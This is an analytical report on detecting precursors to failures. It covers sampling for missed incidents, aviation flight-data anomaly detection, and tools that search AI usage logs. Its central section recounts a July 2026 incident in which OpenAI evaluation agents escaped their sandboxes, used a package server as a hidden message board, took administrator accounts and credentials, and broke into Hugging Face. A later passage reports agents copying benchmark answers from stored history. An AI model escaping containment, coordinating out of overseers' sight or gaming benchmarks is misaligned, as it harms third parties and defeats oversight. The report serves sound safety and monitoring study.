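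False alarms were also more common for the AI services, making up 11.0 per cent of the incidents their monitors detected, compared with 3.8 per cent elsewhere. Changing thresholds could not have reduced both missed incidents and false alarms. For example, one monitor raised an incident when more than 4 per cent of a service's calls failed over 60 minutes. A higher limit would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses, and a lower one would have had the opposite effect.

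Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immature services and monitors. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The AI services had 25.9 different monitors per 100 incidents detected by monitors, compared with 74.4 for other services. Users often had to report bad answers because the software returned them without an error. More varied monitors might catch such failures, but each one also adds false alarms. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so current services may do better.

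### Checking what nobody flagged

Reviewers can estimate unreported misses by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this takes a very long time when failures are rare. If they read n sessions and find no serious case, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean sessions, which take more than 800 hours to read, the monitor could still be missing up to 3,000 serious sessions a day. Showing that it misses fewer than 100 a day would take about 300,000 clean sessions and 25,000 hours.

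Random checks are much better at finding common failures that the monitor wasn't designed to detect. If 1 in 500 sessions contained such a failure, a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain four on average.

To find rare failures, reviewers can concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold. On the invented day, lowering the threshold from medium to low added about 90,000 sessions, five of them serious. A session from this group is about 55 times as likely to be serious as one picked at random from everything unflagged. To estimate the total number of misses, analysts have to weight each case by how likely the sample was to include it. They also have to sample some low-scoring sessions, or they would learn nothing about failures the monitor scores as normal.

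The company can also plant known cases, such as recordings of an agent misusing a password in a test, among the real sessions. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 planted cases but reviewers dismiss six of those 18, the company needs to help its reviewers before it buys a better monitor. Planted cases measure performance only on failures that somebody thought to imitate, and reviewers who learn to recognise planted cases will seem better at catching real failures than they are.

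## What warnings came before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Real failures can test a company's monitoring in ways that planted cases can't. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

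The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had given many of them no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they could fetch software from its internal package server. Over several weeks, agents turned that server into a shared message board and a route to the internet.

### The signals in order

The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each task is to exploit a flaw in a piece of software.

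| Date | What happened | Who saw it at the time | How they judged it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, one agent attacked the package server and failed, and others left notes there asking for a missing file | Apparently nobody | – | – |
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Unknown | No reported action |
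| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of the package server and created two administrator accounts | Apparently nobody | – | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | No need to stop the evaluation | Let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the package server, and an alert followed | Incident responders, who found an unauthorised account and other changes | A compromise of the server at administrator level | Took the server offline, rebuilt it, told its supplier about the flaw, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
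| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | – | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI staff | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server | Incident responders | Linked to ExploitGym, and the next day to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

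Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, gives the same dates for the administrator access, the crash and the restart. But it covers only events from 26 June onward, and excludes the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators saw only one agent's transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

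Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also describe the May and June signals, but both rely on OpenAI's report. The evidence for what staff saw in late May and on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts this embarrassing, so the greater concern is that it left some out.

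One earlier warning appears only in the press. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the intrusion to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously. No event rule would have picked up the emails, because they warned about a gap in monitoring rather than anything an agent had done.

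### Which signals would have counted as events?

Under the access rule defined earlier, an agent's use of any account, machine or file outside its written access list counts as an event. Grading each signal twice helps avoid judging staff by facts they learned later. The grades below use that rule's illustrative severity levels and treat the package server as a live system because other research work depended on it.

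| Signal | Level, from what staff saw | Level, from what OpenAI later found |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attack on the package server, 8 May | Not seen | 0 |
| Internet access, late May | 1 | 3 |
| Network scan, 27 June | 1 | 3 |
| Unauthorised administrator account, 5 July | 3 | 3 |
| Unusual activity, 19 July | 1 | 3 |

The late May signal rises to level 3 because on 26 May agents also used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. It doesn't say whether the team that noticed the internet access also knew about the repository. The 27 June alert rises to level 3 because agents had created their two administrator accounts the evening before.

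A severity level alone might not have helped, because staff would have rated two of the most important warnings low. The rule's confirmation condition might have helped more, because it requires a reviewer to look at the log of the system that the agent reached. On 27 June that was the package server, and a careful reviewer could have found two administrator accounts less than a day old. Some responders might still have missed them.

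The rule would not have flagged the message board. The agents needed only the shared package server credentials OpenAI had given them to create the first board. If the access list named only accounts and machines, it would have allowed one agent to leave a note for another. OpenAI would have had to state explicitly that sessions may not exchange information. The board was a warning that a rule based on known limits could easily miss, like the damage to the A321's nose gear, which occurred without exceeding any threshold.

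A test of hacking ability also needs an unusually precise list of what agents may access. Agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a network scan could look like a normal part of the test. The responders may have reasoned this way on 27 June, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. If the list had named the one target each agent was allowed to attack, a scan of the research network would clearly have violated it.

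### Detection, grading or authority to stop?

People at OpenAI detected what the agents were doing in late May and on 27 June, but they underestimated how serious it was or did not tell the people who needed to know. When the package server crashed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been using it to communicate with one another.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders recognised a serious compromise, shut down the server and closed the route that the agents had used to gain control, but they did not change the agents. METR's earliest transcripts from the restarted evaluations begin at around 21:00 on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July an agent had regained internet access.

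OpenAI says that the agents involved in July were trained while the first message board and the internet route existed. Its later analysis found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the relevant training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them. This makes it plausible that the May and June signals were true precursors. Before restarting the tests, leaders who knew about all of these signals might have asked what the agents had learned, instead of looking only at the server.

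Detection failed during the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), but did not run them on these evaluations. It had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full capabilities. Monitoring the models without blocking their actions would not have affected that measurement.

A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package server in their evidence.

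It is harder to tell whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the agents. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation on 27 June wasn't necessary, and nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to stop it but couldn't. Still, OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The executives' reported answer to the two employees also suggests that anyone who wanted to delay a test would have met some resistance.

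The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors.

The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the weeks from late May to 7 July well. But from 8 to 13 July there was no alert to respond to, so the main failure in that period was in detection.

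### Trends that nobody was tracking

OpenAI later found two patterns that could have served as leading indicators. One concerned tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

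(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The figure counts tasks, not agents, so it doesn't mean that an agent with an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. But the list of unsolved tasks came from results that existed before the July runs, so OpenAI could have removed those tasks or watched the agents working on them more closely. Participation in the message board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, another condition the company could see and control.

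The other pattern was in how agents communicated during training. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found a sharp rise in the rate of more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, so a company that counted every unauthorised message equally would have seen little sign of the rise.

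OpenAI found these patterns after it knew what to look for, so they still need testing on future training runs.

### OpenAI's verdict and its new rules

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have", which is an admission of a mistake. In the post, OpenAI also accepts that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident.

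OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For its more capable Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

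On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. The responders on 27 June had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI is still developing the severity levels that would determine whether it did. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

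An hour may be too long for some steps of an attack. On 11 July, agents first extracted secret data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on the message board. But they didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, so a pause within an hour could still have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

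OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if they had been running. But the company improved the monitors on exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do worse on an attack that looks different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many pauses the new rule will cause.

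People had already given much more than a day's warning. The team in late May noticed the problem more than six weeks before the breach, the on-call responders had two weeks' warning, and the responders on 5 July had more than five days. Better monitors would have filled the gap from 8 July, but somebody needed to act on the earlier warnings.

### What the report leaves out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its instructions to the agents, and that its report contains no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at a security conference. The accompanying blog post does quote some messages. Hugging Face published a more technical report, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

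For anyone studying precursors, the more important omission is that OpenAI doesn't explain why the team in late May did not pass on what it saw, or why the responders on 27 June thought the evaluation could continue. Without those reasons, it is hard to know whether the staff needed a better definition, more information or more time.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many similar signals came to nothing, so hindsight can make the 27 June alert look more predictive than it was. The published record is consistent with it being one of four such alerts that year, or one of 200. If only that alert preceded an intrusion, the chance of serious trouble after such an alert was 25 per cent in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second. At 0.5 per cent, letting the evaluation run may have looked reasonable.

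METR's figures can't settle whether the message board was a precursor to the attack. Of roughly 1,200 agents that used the board from 8 July, about 700 (58 per cent) joined the attack, but they planned it on the board, so their participation counts as one failure rather than 700. METR also analysed only agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison group. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. That count covers only failures, so it can't be used to work out how many warnings were harmless.

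A company can still decide in advance how likely an intrusion must be for an alert to justify a pause. Suppose a day's pause costs £20,000, an intrusion costs £10 million, and pausing prevents half of intrusions. By the break-even formula used earlier for reviewing alarms, a pause is worthwhile if at least 1 alert in 250 precedes an intrusion. With these invented costs, OpenAI should have paused on 27 June if that day's alert was the only one in 200 to precede an intrusion, but not if it was the only one in 1,000.

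## How are unknown patterns found in flight data?

A flight can go wrong in a way that no rule covers, just as an ordinary access list would not have forbidden the message board that OpenAI's agents built. One response is undirected search, which looks for unusual or recurring patterns without categories fixed in advance. Anthropic did this when it grouped similar tool calls. Another response is precursor mining, in which a model is trained on flights that ended in a known kind of event to identify which earlier moments pointed to it.

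### What a list of rules misses

Most exceedance rules check one or two values at a set point in the flight. *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* (Oehling and Barry, 2019) describes a large airline whose software had 134 types of exceedance event, refined over 15 years. In three years, three aircraft flew a full circle during final approach, but none of the event types covered this, and neither the airline's analysts nor its software supplier had thought of it.

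Rules can also miss a flight that is slightly wrong in several ways at once. One A320 extended its flaps and landing gear late while approaching a major European airport, triggering two medium-severity events. Another triggered five on a single approach. The airline's pilots reviewed only high-severity events, so nobody looked at either flight. When reviewers later saw the flights, they rated both serious enough to investigate.

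### Grouping similar flights

Airline crews follow standard procedures, so recordings of most flights look much alike. Clustering uses this to sort flights into groups and pick out the ones that belong to none. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, applied it to the take-offs of one airline's Boeing 777s, using 10,674 flights over 11 months. The method has four steps:

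1. Line up the take-offs in time and take nine values, such as airspeed, weight and engine power, for each of 90 seconds. Each take-off becomes a vector, or list, of 810 numbers.
2. Rescale the values so that a height in thousands of feet doesn't swamp an angle of a few degrees. Many of the 810 numbers rise and fall together, so the software can compress them to 98 and keep 99 per cent of the information.
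3. Find the clusters, treating each as a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre and spread.
4. Score each take-off by how well it fits the clusters, and pass the worst fits to experts.

With three clusters, the score comes from:

p(x) = ω₁g₁(x) + ω₂g₂(x) + ω₃g₃(x)

Here x is the take-off's vector, each ω is the share of flights in one cluster, and each g is the height of that cluster's bell curve at x. A take-off far from every cluster has a very low p, and the software flags it if the logarithm of p falls below a cut-off. Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off so that 0.1 per cent of the initial flights fell below it. They suggest that an airline choose this percentage based on how many flights its experts can review. The cut-off is still a threshold taken from past data, but it applies to the whole take-off instead of a single value.

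The three clusters made sense to an expert. One held lighter aircraft that used less power and flew straight out, another held heavier aircraft that also flew straight out, and the third held heavy aircraft that turned after the initial climb. The method also flagged 14 outliers:

- five take-offs with unusually high energy and two with unusually low energy
- three with implausible readings for the angle at which the wing met the air, possibly from a faulty sensor
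- two in which the flaps moved early
- one with a flap setting that didn't match the rest of its data, and one in which the take-off phase started late

In one of the high-energy take-offs, the aircraft was fairly light but its engine power was near the top of the range for any cluster. Neither the weight nor the power would have stood out alone. All the flights ended safely, and Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 mattered for safety.

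The software's main improvement on earlier clustering methods is that it can add new flights without starting again. It scores each new batch against the existing clusters and puts flights that fit poorly in a pool with earlier outliers. If some flights in the pool lie close together, they become a new cluster. The software also moves each old cluster's centre towards its new members. If a cluster of 900 flights gains 100, the new centre is 90 per cent of the old average plus 10 per cent of the average of the 100 new flights.

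Flying habits at the airline didn't change much in those 11 months, so the researchers simulated a change by holding back nearly all the flights in one cluster and then adding them in five batches. The software identified them as a new cluster, and each update took about 1 per cent of the time of a full refit. The updated results gradually diverge from those of a full refit, so the researchers recommend one once the new data are about as large as the original set.

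Updating can lead the software to treat a bad habit as normal if the habit spreads among pilots. The first few cases will be outliers, but once there are enough of them, they will form a cluster that later cases fit into. Experts therefore need to review each new cluster as well as the outliers.

### What pilots thought of the strangest approaches

Finding odd flights is fairly easy, but someone then has to decide whether they matter. Szurgyi (2021), in *Advancing Towards Automatic Detection of Safety Events*, from the American research organisation MITRE, warns that current methods can produce more anomalies than experts can check by hand, and that many are unrelated to safety. Li (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, treats expert review as half of the method and develops charts to help reviewers find the abnormal part of a flight.

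Oehling and Barry searched data from about 1.1 million approaches for unknown patterns. They took six measurements at each of the last ten nautical miles, including height, airspeed and distance from the line of the runway. Because they measured position relative to the runway, they could compare six fleets landing on 895 runways. Most earlier studies had used no more than tens of thousands of flights, often by one type of aircraft.

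Their software gave each approach a score between 0 and 1 by comparing how crowded the data were around it and around its nearest neighbours. An approach just outside a very tight group can therefore get a high score, even if the same distance would be ordinary in a looser group. They flagged the 134 approaches that scored at least 0.99, which is about 1 in 8,000, or less than one a week for this airline. The airline's review pilots then rated how well the remaining safeguards would have prevented an accident, using the same scale as for exceedances.

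| What the reviewers found | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Safety-relevant, and already known from an exceedance | 5 |
| Safety-relevant, and not known before | 17 |
| A recording fault that briefly set the aircraft's direction to zero | 27 |
| Other false positives, such as harmless detours for weather or traffic | 85 |

Precision was 22 out of 134, or 16 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the airline's high-severity exceedances. Filtering out the 27 recording faults would have raised it to 21 per cent. This is a good result for a first attempt compared with rules refined over 15 years, though the rules found far more safety-relevant events in total.

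The 17 new cases include the two A320 approaches with several medium-severity events, which the rules had flagged but graded too low. Reviewers counted only the lowest of the three full circles as safety-relevant. No rule covered full circles, or the swerves three other aircraft made to avoid something on final approach, and the ratings of the swerves also varied.

These ratings depend on judgement. Two reviewers gave slightly different grades to the same approach, which had been flagged to one by an exceedance and to the other by the new method. Nobody knows how many dangerous approaches both methods missed.

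### Learning backwards from an exceedance

Clustering shows that a flight was unusual, but not what that might lead to. Precursor mining starts from the outcome. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, used about 500 landings by Airbus A319s and A320s that were too fast around 1,000 feet, along with landings that were not. The model received one label per flight, indicating whether the exceedance had happened but not when the trouble began.

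Each recording started about 25 nautical miles from the runway and had a reading every quarter of a mile, for a total of about 100 readings of some 60 variables. Janakiraman removed airspeed and closely related variables because the model would otherwise have learned only to identify fast aircraft by their speed.

The model reads the flight in order and keeps a running memory of what it has read. After each reading it gives a probability, p, that the flight is one with an exceedance. The score for the whole flight is the highest of these:

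ŷ = max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀₀)

During training, the penalty is −log ŷ if the flight had an exceedance and −log(1 − ŷ) if it didn't. The penalty is low on a normal flight only if every probability is low, because a single high one would raise the maximum, while on a flight with an exceedance one high probability is enough. Over many flights, the model should learn to assign high probabilities to the kinds of moments that are common before exceedances and rare on other flights.

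In one example, the probability was near zero until the aircraft was 13 miles out. The aircraft then turned towards the runway with an unusually high speed reference, a setting that guides how fast it flies. The engines sped up and the probability rose. At 8 miles the speed reference returned to normal, and the probability fell. Below about 1,500 feet the probability rose again because the flaps, which help slow the aircraft, were extended late. At 1,000 feet the aircraft was still flying too fast.

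This led Janakiraman to check the flaps on all the flights. A mile before the 1,000-foot check, about 85 per cent of normal flights had their final flaps set, compared with only 12 per cent of flights with the exceedance. Late flaps were about six times as common on flights with the exceedance as on normal flights (88 per cent against 15). If 1 flight in 100 had the exceedance, about 6 per cent of flights with late flaps would have it. Late flaps may not cause the excess speed, since a crew already flying too fast may delay the flaps for that reason.

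On flights it hadn't seen, the model had an AUROC of 0.98, so it nearly always gave a flight with an exceedance a higher score than a flight without one. Without the running memory, the AUROC fell to 0.94. Janakiraman's earlier method reached 0.83, although he hadn't designed it to classify whole flights. The recordings continued to touchdown, well past the 1,000-foot check, so the AUROC doesn't measure how early the model could warn a crew.

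Janakiraman examined two false positives. On one flight, the speed reference had been too high and somebody corrected it in time, so the model had found a real warning sign on a flight that ended well. On the other, the flaps were late but the speed was normal throughout, and the model was wrong. He concludes that the method needs expert feedback before airlines use it.

The method also needs someone to define the outcome first. Janakiraman started from an existing rule about speed at 1,000 feet, and a model trained on that rule is not trained to detect an aircraft flying in a circle. Labels can come from pilots' reports instead, which would cover problems that no threshold can define, but somebody still has to identify the problem. Late flaps warn of excessive speed, which is itself only a possible warning of an accident.

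### Comparing methods on the same flights

*Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data of Airline Operations* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012) compares three methods on the same 25,519 landings at one airport: the airline's exceedance rules, clustering, and a "multiple kernel" method that also uses the order in which settings such as autopilot modes change. The exceedance rules found at least one event of the highest severity in 729 landings. The last column shows how many of those 729 a random selection of the same size would contain.

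| Method and setting | Landings flagged | Of the 729 severe exceedances | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1 per cent | 277 | 39 | 8 |
| Clustering, 10 per cent | 2,539 | 220 | 73 |
| Multiple kernel, 1 per cent | 203 | 12 | 6 |
| Multiple kernel, 10 per cent | 2,483 | 86 | 71 |

Even at the looser setting, clustering missed 70 per cent of the severe exceedances, and the kernel method did little better than chance. An airline that replaced its rules with either method would miss most of the dangers it already knows about. One landing that both methods missed had three severe exceedances, including a risk of striking the tail. The problem was brief, so the flight as a whole looked ordinary, and the researchers had not included the speed at which the nose rose in their analysis.

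The two searches found problems that the rules had missed or graded too low. One aircraft approached much too fast under high power. The rules recorded only mild exceedances, but experts thought the same approach could lead to an overrun on a shorter runway. Another aircraft landed automatically in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, using one autopilot when procedures required two. The rules flagged that flight for its speed and flap setting, but not for using only one autopilot.

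None of these studies tested clustering and precursor mining on the same flights, so they don't show which is better. Janakiraman compared his model only with others that learn from labelled outcomes. A useful test would run both methods on the same landings, with the same number of reviews for each, and have pilots rate the findings without knowing which method produced them.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

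Odd flights are more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones. In Oehling and Barry's data, approaches with a reviewed exceedance had an average oddness score of 0.56, compared with about 0.3 for all approaches. But most of the oddest approaches were harmless. Das and colleagues give the example of an aircraft landing at its maximum weight, which is unusual only because it has to fly faster than most.

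The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, is to miss an unsafe habit that many pilots share. A search for outliers can do this, as can a threshold taken from past data. According to Das and colleagues, pilots fairly often hold the nose up for too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks a hard landing on the nose wheel, and a search for outliers might have difficulty finding this. The Boeing 777 study may contain another example. In two of its three clusters, an expert saw signs that pilots were raising the nose in two stages during take-off instead of in one smooth movement. The pattern appeared across thousands of supposedly normal flights, and reading the 14 outliers would not have revealed it.

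Precursor mining can find a common habit if the habit makes a specified outcome more likely. Suppose 40 per cent of crews have a habit that triples the chance of a tail strike, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Clustering would treat those crews as normal, but a model trained on tail strikes could learn the pattern because those crews would account for two-thirds of the strikes. If every crew had the habit, neither method would find it, because there would be no flights without it for comparison. A rule based on the flight manual could find it, because the rule compares each flight with how pilots are supposed to fly.

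## What can undirected search of AI usage data find that fixed categories miss?

Clustering flight data relies on crews following the same procedures, but people use AI systems for tasks as varied as debugging code and interpreting dreams, with no standard procedures. An undirected search of AI records must therefore first identify what people and agents are doing.

### How Clio sorts a million conversations

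Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns one of the written answers into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
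3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups, often thousands of them. It assigns each list to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that analysts can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to narrow ones.

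Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At five minutes each, people would need more than 8,000 hours to read them.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and uses another model to remove any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the first summaries and none of the final group summaries. A model made these judgements, though it had been right 98 per cent of the time on a separate test set.

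To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories. Its accuracy fell to 84 per cent on a second set about harmful topics, the conversations that matter most to a safety team, partly, they believe, because the model was evasive about such material. Both tests used topics chosen beforehand, so they show that Clio can sort conversations, but not that it can find a new kind of failure.

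### What the existing checks had missed

Cases of real abuse provide better evidence. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators looked at the accounts and found a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. As with the agent that paid one supplier £900 ten times, the problem was visible only when the individual actions were viewed together. Clio also led investigators to accounts that used an identical complex prompt to get sexual role-play, and to others that were reselling access to Claude.

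For this work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It has also run Clio when it thought unexpected uses were likely, such as after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Many of the election-related groups were harmless, but some led Anthropic to investigate further and remove accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many groups investigators examined and dismissed, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a precision to compare with the 16 per cent that Oehling and Barry found for unusual approaches.

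Clio can also find mistakes in fixed categories. A model gave each conversation a "concern" score, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the disagreements revealed classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The concern score also comes from a model and can also be wrong, though it ranked 200 conversations in much the same order as human reviewers did.

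### Groups that look worse than they are

Clio's descriptions can create false leads. Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot of the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the groups and their sizes, so they couldn't check a suspicious description against the conversations behind it. They first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading groups on Claude's own traffic.

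Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that a model told to identify a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, and the model tends to interpret conversations negatively. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

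Group sizes are also unreliable as counts, since two runs on the same data produce different groups. If one run puts 1,000 similar conversations together and the next splits them into groups of 600 and 400, an analyst who follows only the larger group will see a 40 per cent fall even though the data is the same. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. It also warns that the published accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings.

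### Private details and small groups

Group summaries can expose the people whose conversations they describe. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then sorted the conversations into 54 groups. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

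The leaks stopped when Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and used software to remove identifying strings. The perfect result isn't surprising, because the software had patterns for the planted strings. The software would miss a person whom the summary described without naming. Clio also doesn't write its summaries by quoting, so the 50 out of 52 figure isn't an estimate of its leak rate.

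The protection reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 that disappeared held only about 7 per cent of the planted strings, so they were probably small. Small groups matter to a safety team because a new kind of failure will usually start in a few conversations.

Protecting users' privacy is harder when someone deliberately attacks the system. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and added chats designed to make it reveal a particular user's illness. An attacker who knew the user's age, gender and one symptom could learn the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical on its real traffic. Outside testers from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published groups and failed, but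 Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit didn't adequately cover their attack.

*Urania* (2025) instead offers differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing one person's data can barely change what gets published. It builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. This protects individuals better, but it would tend to hide a failure that happened only once or twice.

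### Searching what agents do

Agents' actions may be easier to search than conversations because many agents attempt the same tasks. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for actions that one group of agents takes more often than others. A model summarises each action without the details of the particular task, and software places similar summaries close together on a map. For each point on the map, it then calculates:

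difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

People read examples from where the difference is largest. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project, they found a previously unknown flaw this way. The original code was still in the project's stored history, and some agents were copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, each of those four models lost about two tasks, and chance could explain part of the drop.

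The method also found two known kinds of cheating on other benchmarks. Across the three cases, reviewers reading actions in its suggested order would reach a clear example after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. But these were benchmark runs with a good comparison group. If every model had copied the old code equally often, comparing models would not have revealed the copying, just as clustering can't find a bad habit that every pilot shares.

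*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then consider whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

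Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's written rules for its models. This makes worsening mood a useful but weak indicator. If 1 per cent of other conversations contained a violation, about 98 per cent of the conversations with worsening mood would still contain none. The method also can't detect harmful advice that pleases the user. When the models grouped the problems they found, the groups matched known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is reassuring but doesn't show how many unknown problems they missed.

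### Categories from robot failures

If a company already knows which sessions failed, it can search them for kinds of failure. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) did this with videos of robots and cars. One model processed the video of each failure and wrote a likely cause. Another sorted the causes into categories several times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and merged the results.

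For kitchen robots, the merged list covered all eight categories that experts had written, while single attempts covered 90 per cent on average. A language model judged these matches. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' explanations in 76 per cent of simulated failures and 57 per cent of real ones.

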